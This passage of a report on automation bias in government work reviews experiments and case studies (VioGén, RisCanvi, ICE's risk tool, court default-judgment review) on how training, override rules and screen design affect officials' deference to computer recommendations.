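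Training in prompting may even increase misplaced reliance on AI. In a field experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group some tasks that suited an AI and others that were beyond it. Some of the consultants were trained in prompting, which may have made them rely more on the AI for work it could not do. A plausible reason is that a course on getting good answers mostly gives people practice with good answers. An agency that introduces a chatbot with a demonstration of what it does well runs the same risk.

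### Meeting the system's errors

Warning people about a computer aid's errors has less effect than letting them experience some, at least for certain kinds of error. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 engineering students a simulated spacecraft whose life-support system sometimes broke down. A computer aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but they had two other small tasks at the same time.

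The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. In the test that followed, the aid handled most faults correctly, failed to announce two, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard the warning missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced such failures in training. The rates were similar for the second unannounced fault, at 22 and 18 per cent, because the students who had only heard the warning had learned the same lesson from the first. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but such a large initial difference is hard to attribute to chance.

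When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, however, 74 per cent of students followed it, and the two groups hardly differed. The training had taught people that the aid might miss a fault, but they did not conclude that it might also misdiagnose one.

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Exposure to errors can therefore reduce omission errors without reducing commission errors, or improve the checking of recommendations without helping people notice what the aid has missed.

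Practice sessions for officials have to include every way the program can fail. Caseworkers who practise on wrong benefit amounts may learn to check amounts but still miss a medical deduction that the program left out.

Students whose training included faults that the automation missed did more of the checking that finds errors. In quiet periods they looked up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the other students. But checking does not always work, since one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information needed to see that it was wrong.

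In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this more closely with 88 engineering students, using a similar simulator. All had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and passed a test. For half, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then worked correctly for either five or 20 faults before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier error | One earlier error |
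|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early wrong diagnosis reduced commission errors from about 20 to about 5 per cent, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Most of the difference came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses before the next wrong one. Among those who saw 20, the early mistake made almost no difference. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit wore off, but they give no reason to think it would last through months of routine cases.

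Students who had met the early error trusted the aid less at first. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but they continued to check more than students who had met no early error. Over two hours they looked at 97 per cent of the relevant information, compared with 92 per cent for the other group.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Four of these five seem not to have taken it in, since they could not properly report what they had seen. A caseworker might likewise open the pay slip because she was taught to, and still approve the wrong figure. An agency that judges its training by how many documents staff open will not detect this problem.

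The extra checking suggests that some of the improvement was real, but neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they may also have become too quick to reject the aid. Both experiments also ended on the day of the exposure, so they did not test whether the effect lasts. After seeing a wrong recommendation in a training course, an official may not meet another for weeks.

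### Practice with feedback

People who never find out whether a computer was right have little chance of learning how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

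With feedback, people went along with the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they did not distinguish between the two, going along with the assistant that was always wrong 48 per cent of the time and the one that was always right 38 per cent. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

A few minutes of practice had a large effect, but people learned how much to trust the assistant as a whole. They did not become good at recognising false arguments. In the first of the four experiments, with 123 undergraduates, an assistant that people had come to trust moved their confidence 46 points towards false claims and 45 points towards all claims, true and false combined. True claims moved people more than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

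Feedback of this kind would protect an office from a program that is nearly always wrong. Most government tools are right more often than that, and staff who learn this from feedback may become more likely to accept the remaining mistakes. To help officials catch errors, feedback would have to show them which kinds of case the program gets wrong. For example, they might learn that the program's income figures are reliable for people with one employer but not for people with irregular hours.

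Officials seldom get prompt feedback in their ordinary work on whether their decisions were right. Even where an auditor can establish the right answer, as in many benefits cases, it may arrive months later, when it is hard to connect with their original reasoning. Training on closed files can supply the correct answer straight away.

Training should not rely on the AI alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news-like claims over four weeks, sometimes after talking to a chatbot that corrected them. They did much better with its help, but their accuracy when judging new claims alone fell steadily over the four weeks. The researchers suspect that short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness caused the decline. A caseworker whose errors a chatbot corrects all day may similarly learn to wait for the correction.

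Years of professional work are also a form of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
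|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners and did no worse when the suggestion was right. This pattern is consistent with better error detection rather than general distrust. Even so, their accuracy fell by 37 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. Experience was also not randomly assigned, so people who stay in radiology may differ from those who have just started.

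Among the food-stamp caseworkers in Los Angeles, years of experience made little difference, possibly because only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, whereas radiologists were tested on a task they do for years. If so, training should use the decisions that officials actually make, and an hour of invented maths puzzles would probably do little for someone who decides disability claims.

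Drawing on 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) think the most promising intervention is to get users to engage with the evidence and verify the advice (*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*). Unlike a lecture, practice with realistic files requires users to do this. Medical teachers have begun to combine lectures with practice. In a pilot described in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot.

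### A trial an agency could run

People in these experiments had time to check and risked nothing by disagreeing with the system. Officials know their rules better than the students knew the spacecraft, which should help them, but their caseloads can leave little time to check, as with the Polish counsellors and their five-minute interviews. An agency that wants to know whether its training works therefore has to test it on its own staff, under their usual conditions.

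A state considering a half-day course for its food-stamp eligibility workers could test it by randomly assigning them to three groups. One group attends a lecture on automation bias and the program's known weak points. Another hears a shorter version and spends the rest of the time on practice files, some with wrong recommendations from the program, learning after each decision whether it was right. The third group waits and takes the better course after the trial. Where staff sit together, trained workers may pass on what they have learned, so the state may have to randomise whole offices, which would require many more people.

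The test files should come from closed claims, with personal details removed. Two auditors would decide the right answer to each without seeing any recommendation, and discard files on which they disagreed. For each official, a computer would then randomly assign each file a right recommendation, a wrong one or none, much as Gosciak and colleagues did with their chatbot's suggestions.

The wrong recommendations should copy mistakes the program has made. Some should be omissions, such as a deduction that the documents support but the program never raised. Without omissions, the state could see fewer commission errors and not notice that staff were still missing what the program failed to raise as often as before.

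Staff will be more careful than usual in a test session, and they will become suspicious if a third of the recommendations are wrong. The state could avoid this by mixing the test files into the ordinary queue over several weeks, as dummy claims that trigger no payments or letters. It should tell staff in advance that some test files are coming, but not which ones. Staff would then have to fit the test files in with their real work, and the training has to succeed under those conditions.

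For each group, the researchers would report over-reliance and under-reliance separately and calculate d′ from the two. Suppose that untrained staff follow 50 per cent of wrong recommendations and reject 10 per cent of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28. If training cuts the first figure to 40 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, d′ rises to 1.53, so staff have become better at detecting errors. If rejections of right recommendations also rise to 15 per cent, d′ is 1.29, so staff have become more willing to reject recommendations but almost no better at detecting errors.

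The trial would also need about 75 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50 to 40 per cent. This assumes that each official sees ten wrong recommendations and that one official's responses to them are modestly correlated (0.1). An experiment the size of Puppart and Aru's could reliably detect only a fall of about 28 percentage points or more. If a fifth of staff are likely to leave before the final test, the state would need to start with about 95 in each group.

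Hearing officers are fewer and their cases take longer, so several states might have to pool their officers for a trial. The physician trial's format could work, with six cases in 75 minutes and advice that participants can consult or ignore. Officers could decide closed appeals with the full record and a draft ruling on the screen. The trial would need an untrained group, which the physician trial lacked, and some appeals should come without a draft.

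The state should test everyone about a week after the course and again after six months, using different files of similar difficulty each time. A record of which documents people opened would help explain the results. If trained staff stop opening the pay slip by the sixth month, they have probably gone back to trusting the program. If they open it and still approve the wrong figure, more reminders to check are unlikely to help, and the staff may need practice reading the evidence.

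If the benefit has faded by then, the state could run another half-day course, or it could leave a few test files in the queue permanently and tell each official, soon after she decides one, whether she was right.

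## Rules for disagreeing with the computer

Training leaves the rules of an office as they were, and those rules determine how much trouble an official takes on when she disagrees with the computer. A disagreement protocol sets out what she must do when she departs from a recommendation. Agencies can choose from several devices, some of which also cover the cases where she agrees:

- **Written reasons for an override** let a manager or a court see why the official departed from the advice.
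- **Written reasons for agreement**, which Citron wanted from hearing officers, make the official name what she relied on.
- **Supervisor approval**, as for Allegheny's flagged families, puts a second person between the official and the override.
- **One-way overrides** let the official change the result in one direction only, usually the more cautious one.
- **A second independent decision** comes from someone who has seen neither the recommendation nor the first official's answer.
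- **Test cases with known errors** show the agency how often its staff follow wrong advice.

Many agencies ask for reasons or approval only when an official overrides the computer's recommendation. This may suit an office whose overrides are mostly no better than chance, like those of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. But a supervisor who reviews only overrides will miss the cases where staff agreed with a wrong recommendation.

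### What the paperwork does

A simple model shows why asking for reasons only for overrides makes officials defer more. Let q be the chance, in the official's own estimate, that the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice costs her L, rejecting right advice costs her M, and the paperwork for an override costs her c. Her expected losses are:

- if she follows the advice: qL
- if she overrides it: (1 − q)M + c

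She overrides when following would cost her more, which happens when

q > (M + c) ÷ (L + M)

In a made-up example, L and M are both 10. With no paperwork, her threshold for overriding is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the paperwork is a burden of 4 to her, the threshold rises to 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. If the burden is 10, the threshold reaches 1 and she never overrides.

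Suppose she has 20 cases in which she puts the chance of an error at 60 per cent, and her estimates are accurate. She would make eight mistakes if she overrode the advice in all 20. The paperwork leads her to follow it in all 20 instead, so she makes 12. The rule makes her act on fewer of the errors she suspects, even though she is as good at spotting them as before.

If agreeing takes the same paperwork as overriding, c appears on both sides and cancels out, so the threshold returns to 0.5. But staff who agree with the computer 95 times in 100 would have to write 100 statements instead of five. They would probably start pasting in a stock sentence when they agree, and overriding would again take more work than agreeing. An agency might avoid this by asking for something short in both cases, such as the name of the document that best supports the result.

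Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing and overriding doesn't change how officials are blamed for mistakes. L and M are the official's own losses, which may differ from the claimant's. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, a study of two Spanish risk tools, argues that an official carries the blame for a wrong override alone, whereas people attribute a wrong agreement to the protocol or to statistical error. In the model, this makes L, the loss from a wrong agreement, small and M, the loss from a wrong override, large. If L is 4 and M is 16, the threshold is 0.8 with no paperwork, and it is still 0.8 when both choices require the same paperwork.

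### Whether accountability reduces errors

The model treats q as fixed, so it can understate the benefit of requiring reasons. Someone who expects to explain her decision may read the file more carefully and so estimate q better. Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for setting bail against a lenient recommendation, but nobody measured whether this made them read more closely or just discouraged them from departing from the recommendation.

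The nearest evidence comes from experiments on accountability. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy on two groups of people. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore seems to matter what people are accountable for. A caseworker judged by how many files she closes is also accountable, but that gives her no reason to check the computer.

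The result for professionals is less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying in ways that matter far more to them than an experimenter's questions, so the extra demand may have added little. In this respect, judges and hearing officers are probably more like the pilots than like laboratory volunteers.

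Accountability might also reduce selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat propose repeating their Dutch teacher experiment with a random half of the participants learning before they choose that they will have to answer for the choice ("pre-decisional" accountability). The abstract gives this prediction and design but no result.

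Any such study would need a large sample. The gap between the Moroccan and Dutch names in the earlier experiment with citizens was only 3.7 percentage points. Even if accountability removed the whole gap, a study would need more than 8,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A null result from a smaller sample would be weak evidence that accountability has no effect.

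Agencies require a written justification in the file, but none of these experiments tested that requirement. It is therefore still unknown whether writing reasons makes officials better at detecting errors.

### VioGén and the one-way override

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks the woman a fixed set of questions and enters her answers. The software returns a risk level, from negligible to extreme, and each level has set protection measures, such as regular visits or patrols. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers may raise the level but not lower it, and they must write an additional report to justify disagreeing.

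Officers accept the computer's risk level about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an account of an outside audit by a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study. All three sources may be repeating one old measurement. The figure also predates a major overhaul of the programme that the Spanish government announced in January 2025, as The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports.

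Martínez Cristóbal interprets the low rate of changes as submission to the machine, but that is hard to establish because officers can only raise scores. Suppose an officer thinks that five scores in 100 are too low and another five are too high. She raises the five low ones and has to leave the five high ones. The record shows 95 per cent agreement, although she disagreed with ten scores and changed every one she was allowed to.

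There is a good reason for the rule. A woman left unprotected may be killed, whereas unnecessary protection mostly takes up police time (though another woman may need that time more). But when one mistake is so much worse than the other, officers ought to act on quite small probabilities, and that makes paperwork especially harmful. Suppose L is 100 and M is 5, which are again invented figures. Without paperwork, an officer should raise a low score whenever she thinks the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 4.8 per cent. If the burden of the extra report to her is 4, the threshold rises to about 8.6 per cent. An officer who puts the chance at 8 per cent would raise the score only if she did not have to write the report.

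Probabilities of that size are realistic here. According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8 per cent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Officers also raise scores less often when they feel overworked, according to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, as the model predicts if a tired officer finds the extra report more of a burden.

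Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. The scores can be terribly wrong, but we can't tell from these cases how often an officer had evidence that should have led her to raise the score. To find out, someone would have to reread the files, mixed in with those of women who came to no further harm, without knowing which were which.

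If officers can raise a score but get no guidance on doing so, two women who give the same answers may receive different protection depending on who takes the report. Eticas also makes this point in its audit. Women are seldom able to object, since only 35 per cent of those in the audit knew their score, though Eticas cautions that its sample was not representative.

### RisCanvi and approval by a validator

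Since 2009, Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates five risks, including whether a prisoner will reoffend violently or fail to return from leave. By 2022 it affected the cases of about 7,713 people, according to an audit cited by Euronews (2024). Psychologists, lawyers, educators and social workers record evidence on up to 43 risk factors, and a fixed formula turns this evidence into a risk level. A colleague called a validator then decides whether the level fits the evidence.

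About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi are validators. A Catalan official said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in at least 95 per cent of cases. The Spanish magazine *Telos* cites a count by the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, which found that prison staff had contradicted the tool in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses, or about 2,900 times.

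A validator does not make a second independent decision, because she works from evidence her colleagues selected and with the computer's answer in front of her. If the evidence is poor, she has little to check that answer against.

RisCanvi assessments often seem to be done poorly, judging from the 20 interviews Alemán Aróstegui (2023) carried out with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The prison's committee must have an assessment before it decides on leave, parole or a move to a more open regime, and postpones the case if there isn't one. Staff complained that they lacked the time to do the assessments properly, and some described churning them out. Several had started using the tool before they were trained. Some also thought the administration had introduced it partly to have a justification ready when a decision went wrong.

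Two of the professionals said that staff sometimes alter the evidence slightly to lower later ratings. The validator never sees this kind of override, and the 3.2 per cent does not include it. The Polish counsellors do much the same when they choose answers with the profile in mind. The interviews with front-line staff covered only two prisons, so they establish that staff alter evidence but not how often.

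Whether staff should disagree with RisCanvi more often depends on its errors, which have shifted from false alarms to missed cases. AlgorithmWatch reports figures from 2014 showing that 82 per cent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. The prison service later adjusted the cut-offs to reduce false alarms. According to Martínez Cristóbal, an audit published in 2024 found that the full version had missed 72 per cent of the prisoners who reoffended violently, and the shorter screening version had missed 84 per cent. Staff would have had to lower risk levels to correct the earlier errors and would have to raise them to correct the recent ones, so a rule that let them change the level in only one direction would not work for both.

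A 3 per cent override rate could probably achieve little. Suppose that ten of every 100 prisoners would reoffend violently if released. The full version would miss about seven of them. Even if all three or so overrides caught a real miss, four would be left. Some of those four would have given nobody any reason for concern, so deference would not explain all of them.

### When the software stopped recommending release

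American immigration officers kept the right to override their software after it could no longer recommend release, the option many detainees needed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2013. It considers a person's criminal history, family ties and time in the country, and recommends whether to detain them while their case continues. Slate's *How Automation Bias Encourages the Use of Flawed Algorithms* says the tool originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, and referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option after the 2016 election.

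Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York field office decided to release about 47 per cent of detainees labelled low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released 3 per cent. The figures come from records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union.

Staff could override the tool both before and after the change. But an officer who could once release someone by agreeing with the computer now had to depart from its recommendation or go through a supervisor. In the model, c rose from zero to a positive value for every release. Trust in the computer's judgment is a poor explanation for any effect of the change, because a tool that cannot recommend release gives no information about whether a particular person should be released.

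Removing the release option may not have caused the fall. A new administration that wanted more detention took office in January 2017, and managers could have told officers to stop releasing people whatever the software showed. In that case, the removal would be another result of the policy, and the rate might have dropped just as far if the option had stayed. The people labelled low-risk may also have changed, if ICE began arresting different people or altered how the tool assigned the label.

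Dated records could separate some of these explanations. If releases fell in the week of the software change rather than when new instructions went out, the software would look more important. The removal of the bond option in 2015 would make a better test, because no change of government coincided with it. The published rate doesn't provide this test because it covers release, not bond, and averages the whole period from 2013 to mid-2017.

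On either account, the right to override protected very few people. For the right to be effective, an agency has to let officers choose any lawful outcome without needing an exception.

### Checking the agreements too

Unlike most of the other devices, second decisions and test cases examine cases where the official went along with the computer. Suppose wrong advice misleads half of the officials who see it, and 30 per cent of those who don't see it make the same mistake. If two officials decide each case and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 15 of 100 such cases when only one sees the advice, and in 25 when both do. The real figures would be higher, because some files are hard for everyone, and in Berger and colleagues' datasets people who had not seen the AI's answer often made the same mistakes as the AI.

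A third official would have to settle the cases where the first two disagree, so the procedure more than doubles the work. Few benefits offices could do that for every claim. Agencies could use it for a random sample of cases, or only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as removing a child from a family.

Test cases are cheaper, and airport security has long used them. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. Real bombs are so rare that she might otherwise work for years without finding out how good she is at spotting them. The practice shows that an organisation can run tests during live work on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about automation bias, because a screener traditionally searches the image herself, with no recommendation to defer to.

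In a benefits office, planted errors would also change the official's incentives. Normally nobody finds out when she follows wrong advice, so she faces few consequences. Test cases in her queue would expose some of these mistakes, which would raise L without adding paperwork to an override. As in a trial of training, some of the planted recommendations must be right, or she could pass every test by rejecting everything.

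The results are too imprecise to judge individuals. An official who meets two planted errors a month will have seen 24 in a year. If she follows 12 of them, her true rate of following errors could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. An office of 30 officials would produce 720 results, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points, or somewhat more because each person's answers tend to be similar. That is accurate enough to tell whether a new rule on overrides has made a large difference, but a manager who used the tests to discipline one official would mostly be acting on chance results.

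## How the display of advice changes deference

Rules on overrides affect how hard it is for an official to disagree with the computer, while screen design can affect what she reads before deciding and in what order. Researchers have tested several designs, but almost never on officials.

### Deciding before the advice appears

The simplest change is to hide the recommendation until the official has recorded her own answer. She has to look at the file first, and a wrong recommendation may then contradict something she has already written down. Screeners in Allegheny County followed roughly this procedure, normally recommending a decision before they ran the tool.

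Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of an AI's advice affects how people judge a defendant's guilt. According to Romeo and Conti's review, participants who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared showing the AI's answer first with having doctors decide first, in a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Showing the AI's answer first improved the doctors' accuracy but also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who decided first tended to keep their own answer if the AI disagreed, and could come to trust the AI too much afterwards if it agreed. The quiz teams in Gor and colleagues' tournament behaved similarly when an AI repeated their mistake.

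Deciding before seeing the advice suits officials who are fairly accurate on their own. A beginner facing a difficult rule may write down a wrong answer and then stick to it despite good advice.

Caseworkers asked to record their own judgment before seeing a recommendation need time to form one, and those who enter any answer just to reach the recommendation get no benefit from recording it. Cao and colleagues (2023) limited how long 40 people could study a problem before seeing the AI's answer, and how long they had to decide afterwards. People with less time to decide moved further towards the AI's answer, while people with more time to study the problem relied more on themselves. The effects were weaker on a spatial reasoning task.

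### Cognitive forcing

Recording a first judgment is one kind of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds in an experiment with 199 people, who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. Others saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and others only after a wait. The rest saw it immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, or had no AI.

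People in the forcing groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than people who saw its suggestions immediately. Romeo and Conti report that both sets of groups performed about equally well when the AI was right. This pattern suggests that people in the forcing groups were better at detecting errors, not just more distrustful of the AI in general.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mentally demanding work, benefited more than others. An agency cannot assume that all its staff have this trait, and an official who dislikes the extra step can do something else during a delay.

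Participants also trusted and preferred the simpler displays, and they tended to give lower ratings to the designs they performed better with. An agency that chose a new display by staff vote could therefore end up with the one that protects claimants least.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation gives the official the reason for the computer's result, for example that a state database shows higher wages than the claimant reported. In principle, she can check the reason and reject the recommendation if the reason is bad. A confidence score should help her decide which recommendations to check.

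Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heat maps that highlighted suspicious areas. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

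Changing the kind of explanation shown with advice has not solved automation bias. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) gave 41 people four kinds of explanation while they screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none made them significantly better at detecting wrong recommendations. Complicated explanations can overload people, but in a study of antidepressant choices, the simplest explanations misled clinicians most.

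In an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Benefits software might make its answer easy to check by giving the page number of the pay slip it used, but a paragraph about its reasoning probably wouldn't make checking easier.

Only three of the review's 35 experiments concerned public administration, and 11 were about healthcare. The review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on interfaces. The evidence on how public officials respond to explanations comes from police officers, whose trust in a recommendation did not change significantly when Selten and colleagues added an explanation.

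Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations can improve results without helping people spot mistakes. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, had all bought or evaluated used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable, with photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict, which was right for 75 per cent of the listings. Some also saw an explanation, and some saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

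| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.3 |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.2 |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.4 |

The last column, calculated from the group averages with the signal-detection formula, hardly changes, so people with the fullest display were little better at telling right advice from wrong. They made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. If they had accepted every verdict, 75 per cent of their decisions would have been correct.

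At these rates, the same display would lower accuracy if the AI were right in fewer than about 47 per cent of cases. With advice as bad as the MiDAS fraud findings that Michigan later reviewed, the fullest display would have lowered the share of correct decisions by about seven percentage points.

The separate verdicts influenced people only when they agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that it was right. Participants could not have known this, and in many real systems agreement probably is informative. But two checks in a benefits program can also agree because both use the same outdated wage record, and an official who sees two green ticks may then be more confident than she should be.

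That experiment did not include confidence scores, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested them as part of a larger study at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output, and gave one group no help.

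The main results come from 280 sentences on which the assistant had little confidence. Its verdict was right for about 60 per cent of them, while unaided workers were right for about 69 per cent. When the assistant was wrong, workers who saw its verdict and confidence score did worse than unaided workers (p = .042). The scores were fairly well calibrated and never exceeded 62 per cent for these sentences, yet people still followed the verdict. Workers who also saw the reasoning and evidence did worse than unaided workers too, and the statistical evidence for that difference was stronger (p < .001).

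### Evidence in place of a verdict

One group in Jain and colleagues' experiment saw only the search results and the quotations the assistant had selected. The screen did not show the assistant's verdict or reasoning, so these workers had to draw their own conclusions.

Workers whose display hid the assistant's verdict judged 79.3 per cent of sentences correctly when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent and unaided workers 61.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was the only display that helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict scored higher, at 86 per cent, when the assistant was right, but lost that advantage when it was wrong.

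The result does not show that people can resist misleading evidence. If an assistant finds good quotations but draws the wrong conclusion from them, hiding the conclusion removes the only bad part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified cases by the final verdict and did not check whether each quotation was sound. A benefits program that selects the wrong employer's pay slip would mislead an official even if it gave no verdict.

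The benefit also disappeared as workers gained experience. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided workers from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate (p = .004). An agency that tests a display on new recruits could therefore overestimate its benefit to experienced staff.

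Another way to avoid a single verdict is to give arguments for and against several answers. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tried this with 450 members of the public in Germany. Participants looked through an invented social-media feed, reported illegal posts and chose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions with none selected in advance.

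Each participant with an AI got correct help on one illegal post and incorrect help on another. When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of those who saw arguments on each side chose the right provision, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0 and 86.7 per cent respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The advantage was largest when the wrong provision was plausible, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. It was smaller for irrelevant provisions, which people rejected more easily anyway. A caseworker deciding between two similar rules on household membership also faces a plausible wrong option.

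However, the researchers changed two things at once. The single-suggestion screen highlighted an answer and the other did not, so removing the highlight may explain much of the difference in results. Some of the arguments for provisions other than the AI's preferred one were only minimal or placeholder text, which makes it less likely that people succeeded just by weighing good arguments.

Jain and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. One of their displays made a full case for the sentence being accurate and another for it being inaccurate. Workers who saw this display did no better than unaided workers when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong, possibly because they ignored the display. Arguments about which legal provision applies may be more useful to people who don't know the law than arguments about a fact they could look up.

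Even when people in the German experiment chose better provisions, they did not write better reasons for their choices. Two trained coders rated the explanations from all three groups as similar in quality. A court that judges officials' care by their written reasons might therefore miss an improvement in their decisions.

### A court tool with citations

The experiment closest to a public official's work concerns default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases, so often nobody points out mistakes to court staff. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the county's court had granted judgment to companies that buy debts. They found that 4 per cent had a defect that should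 have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and another 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys on an AI tool that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it displays "satisfied" or "not satisfied", a short explanation and quotations linked to their source pages. The software locates every quotation in the original documents before using it, which should prevent invented ones. Unlike the evidence-only display in the fact-checking study, this tool gives a verdict.

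Sixty-six law students took an 80-minute course and then each reviewed 12 cases, either with or without the tool. Those with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 per cent less time. The statistically significant time savings on individual requirements ranged from 24 to 34 per cent. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have caught.

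Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting valid paperwork. That helps the court and the companies, whereas a defendant needs someone to notice the defects. The results on defects were mixed:

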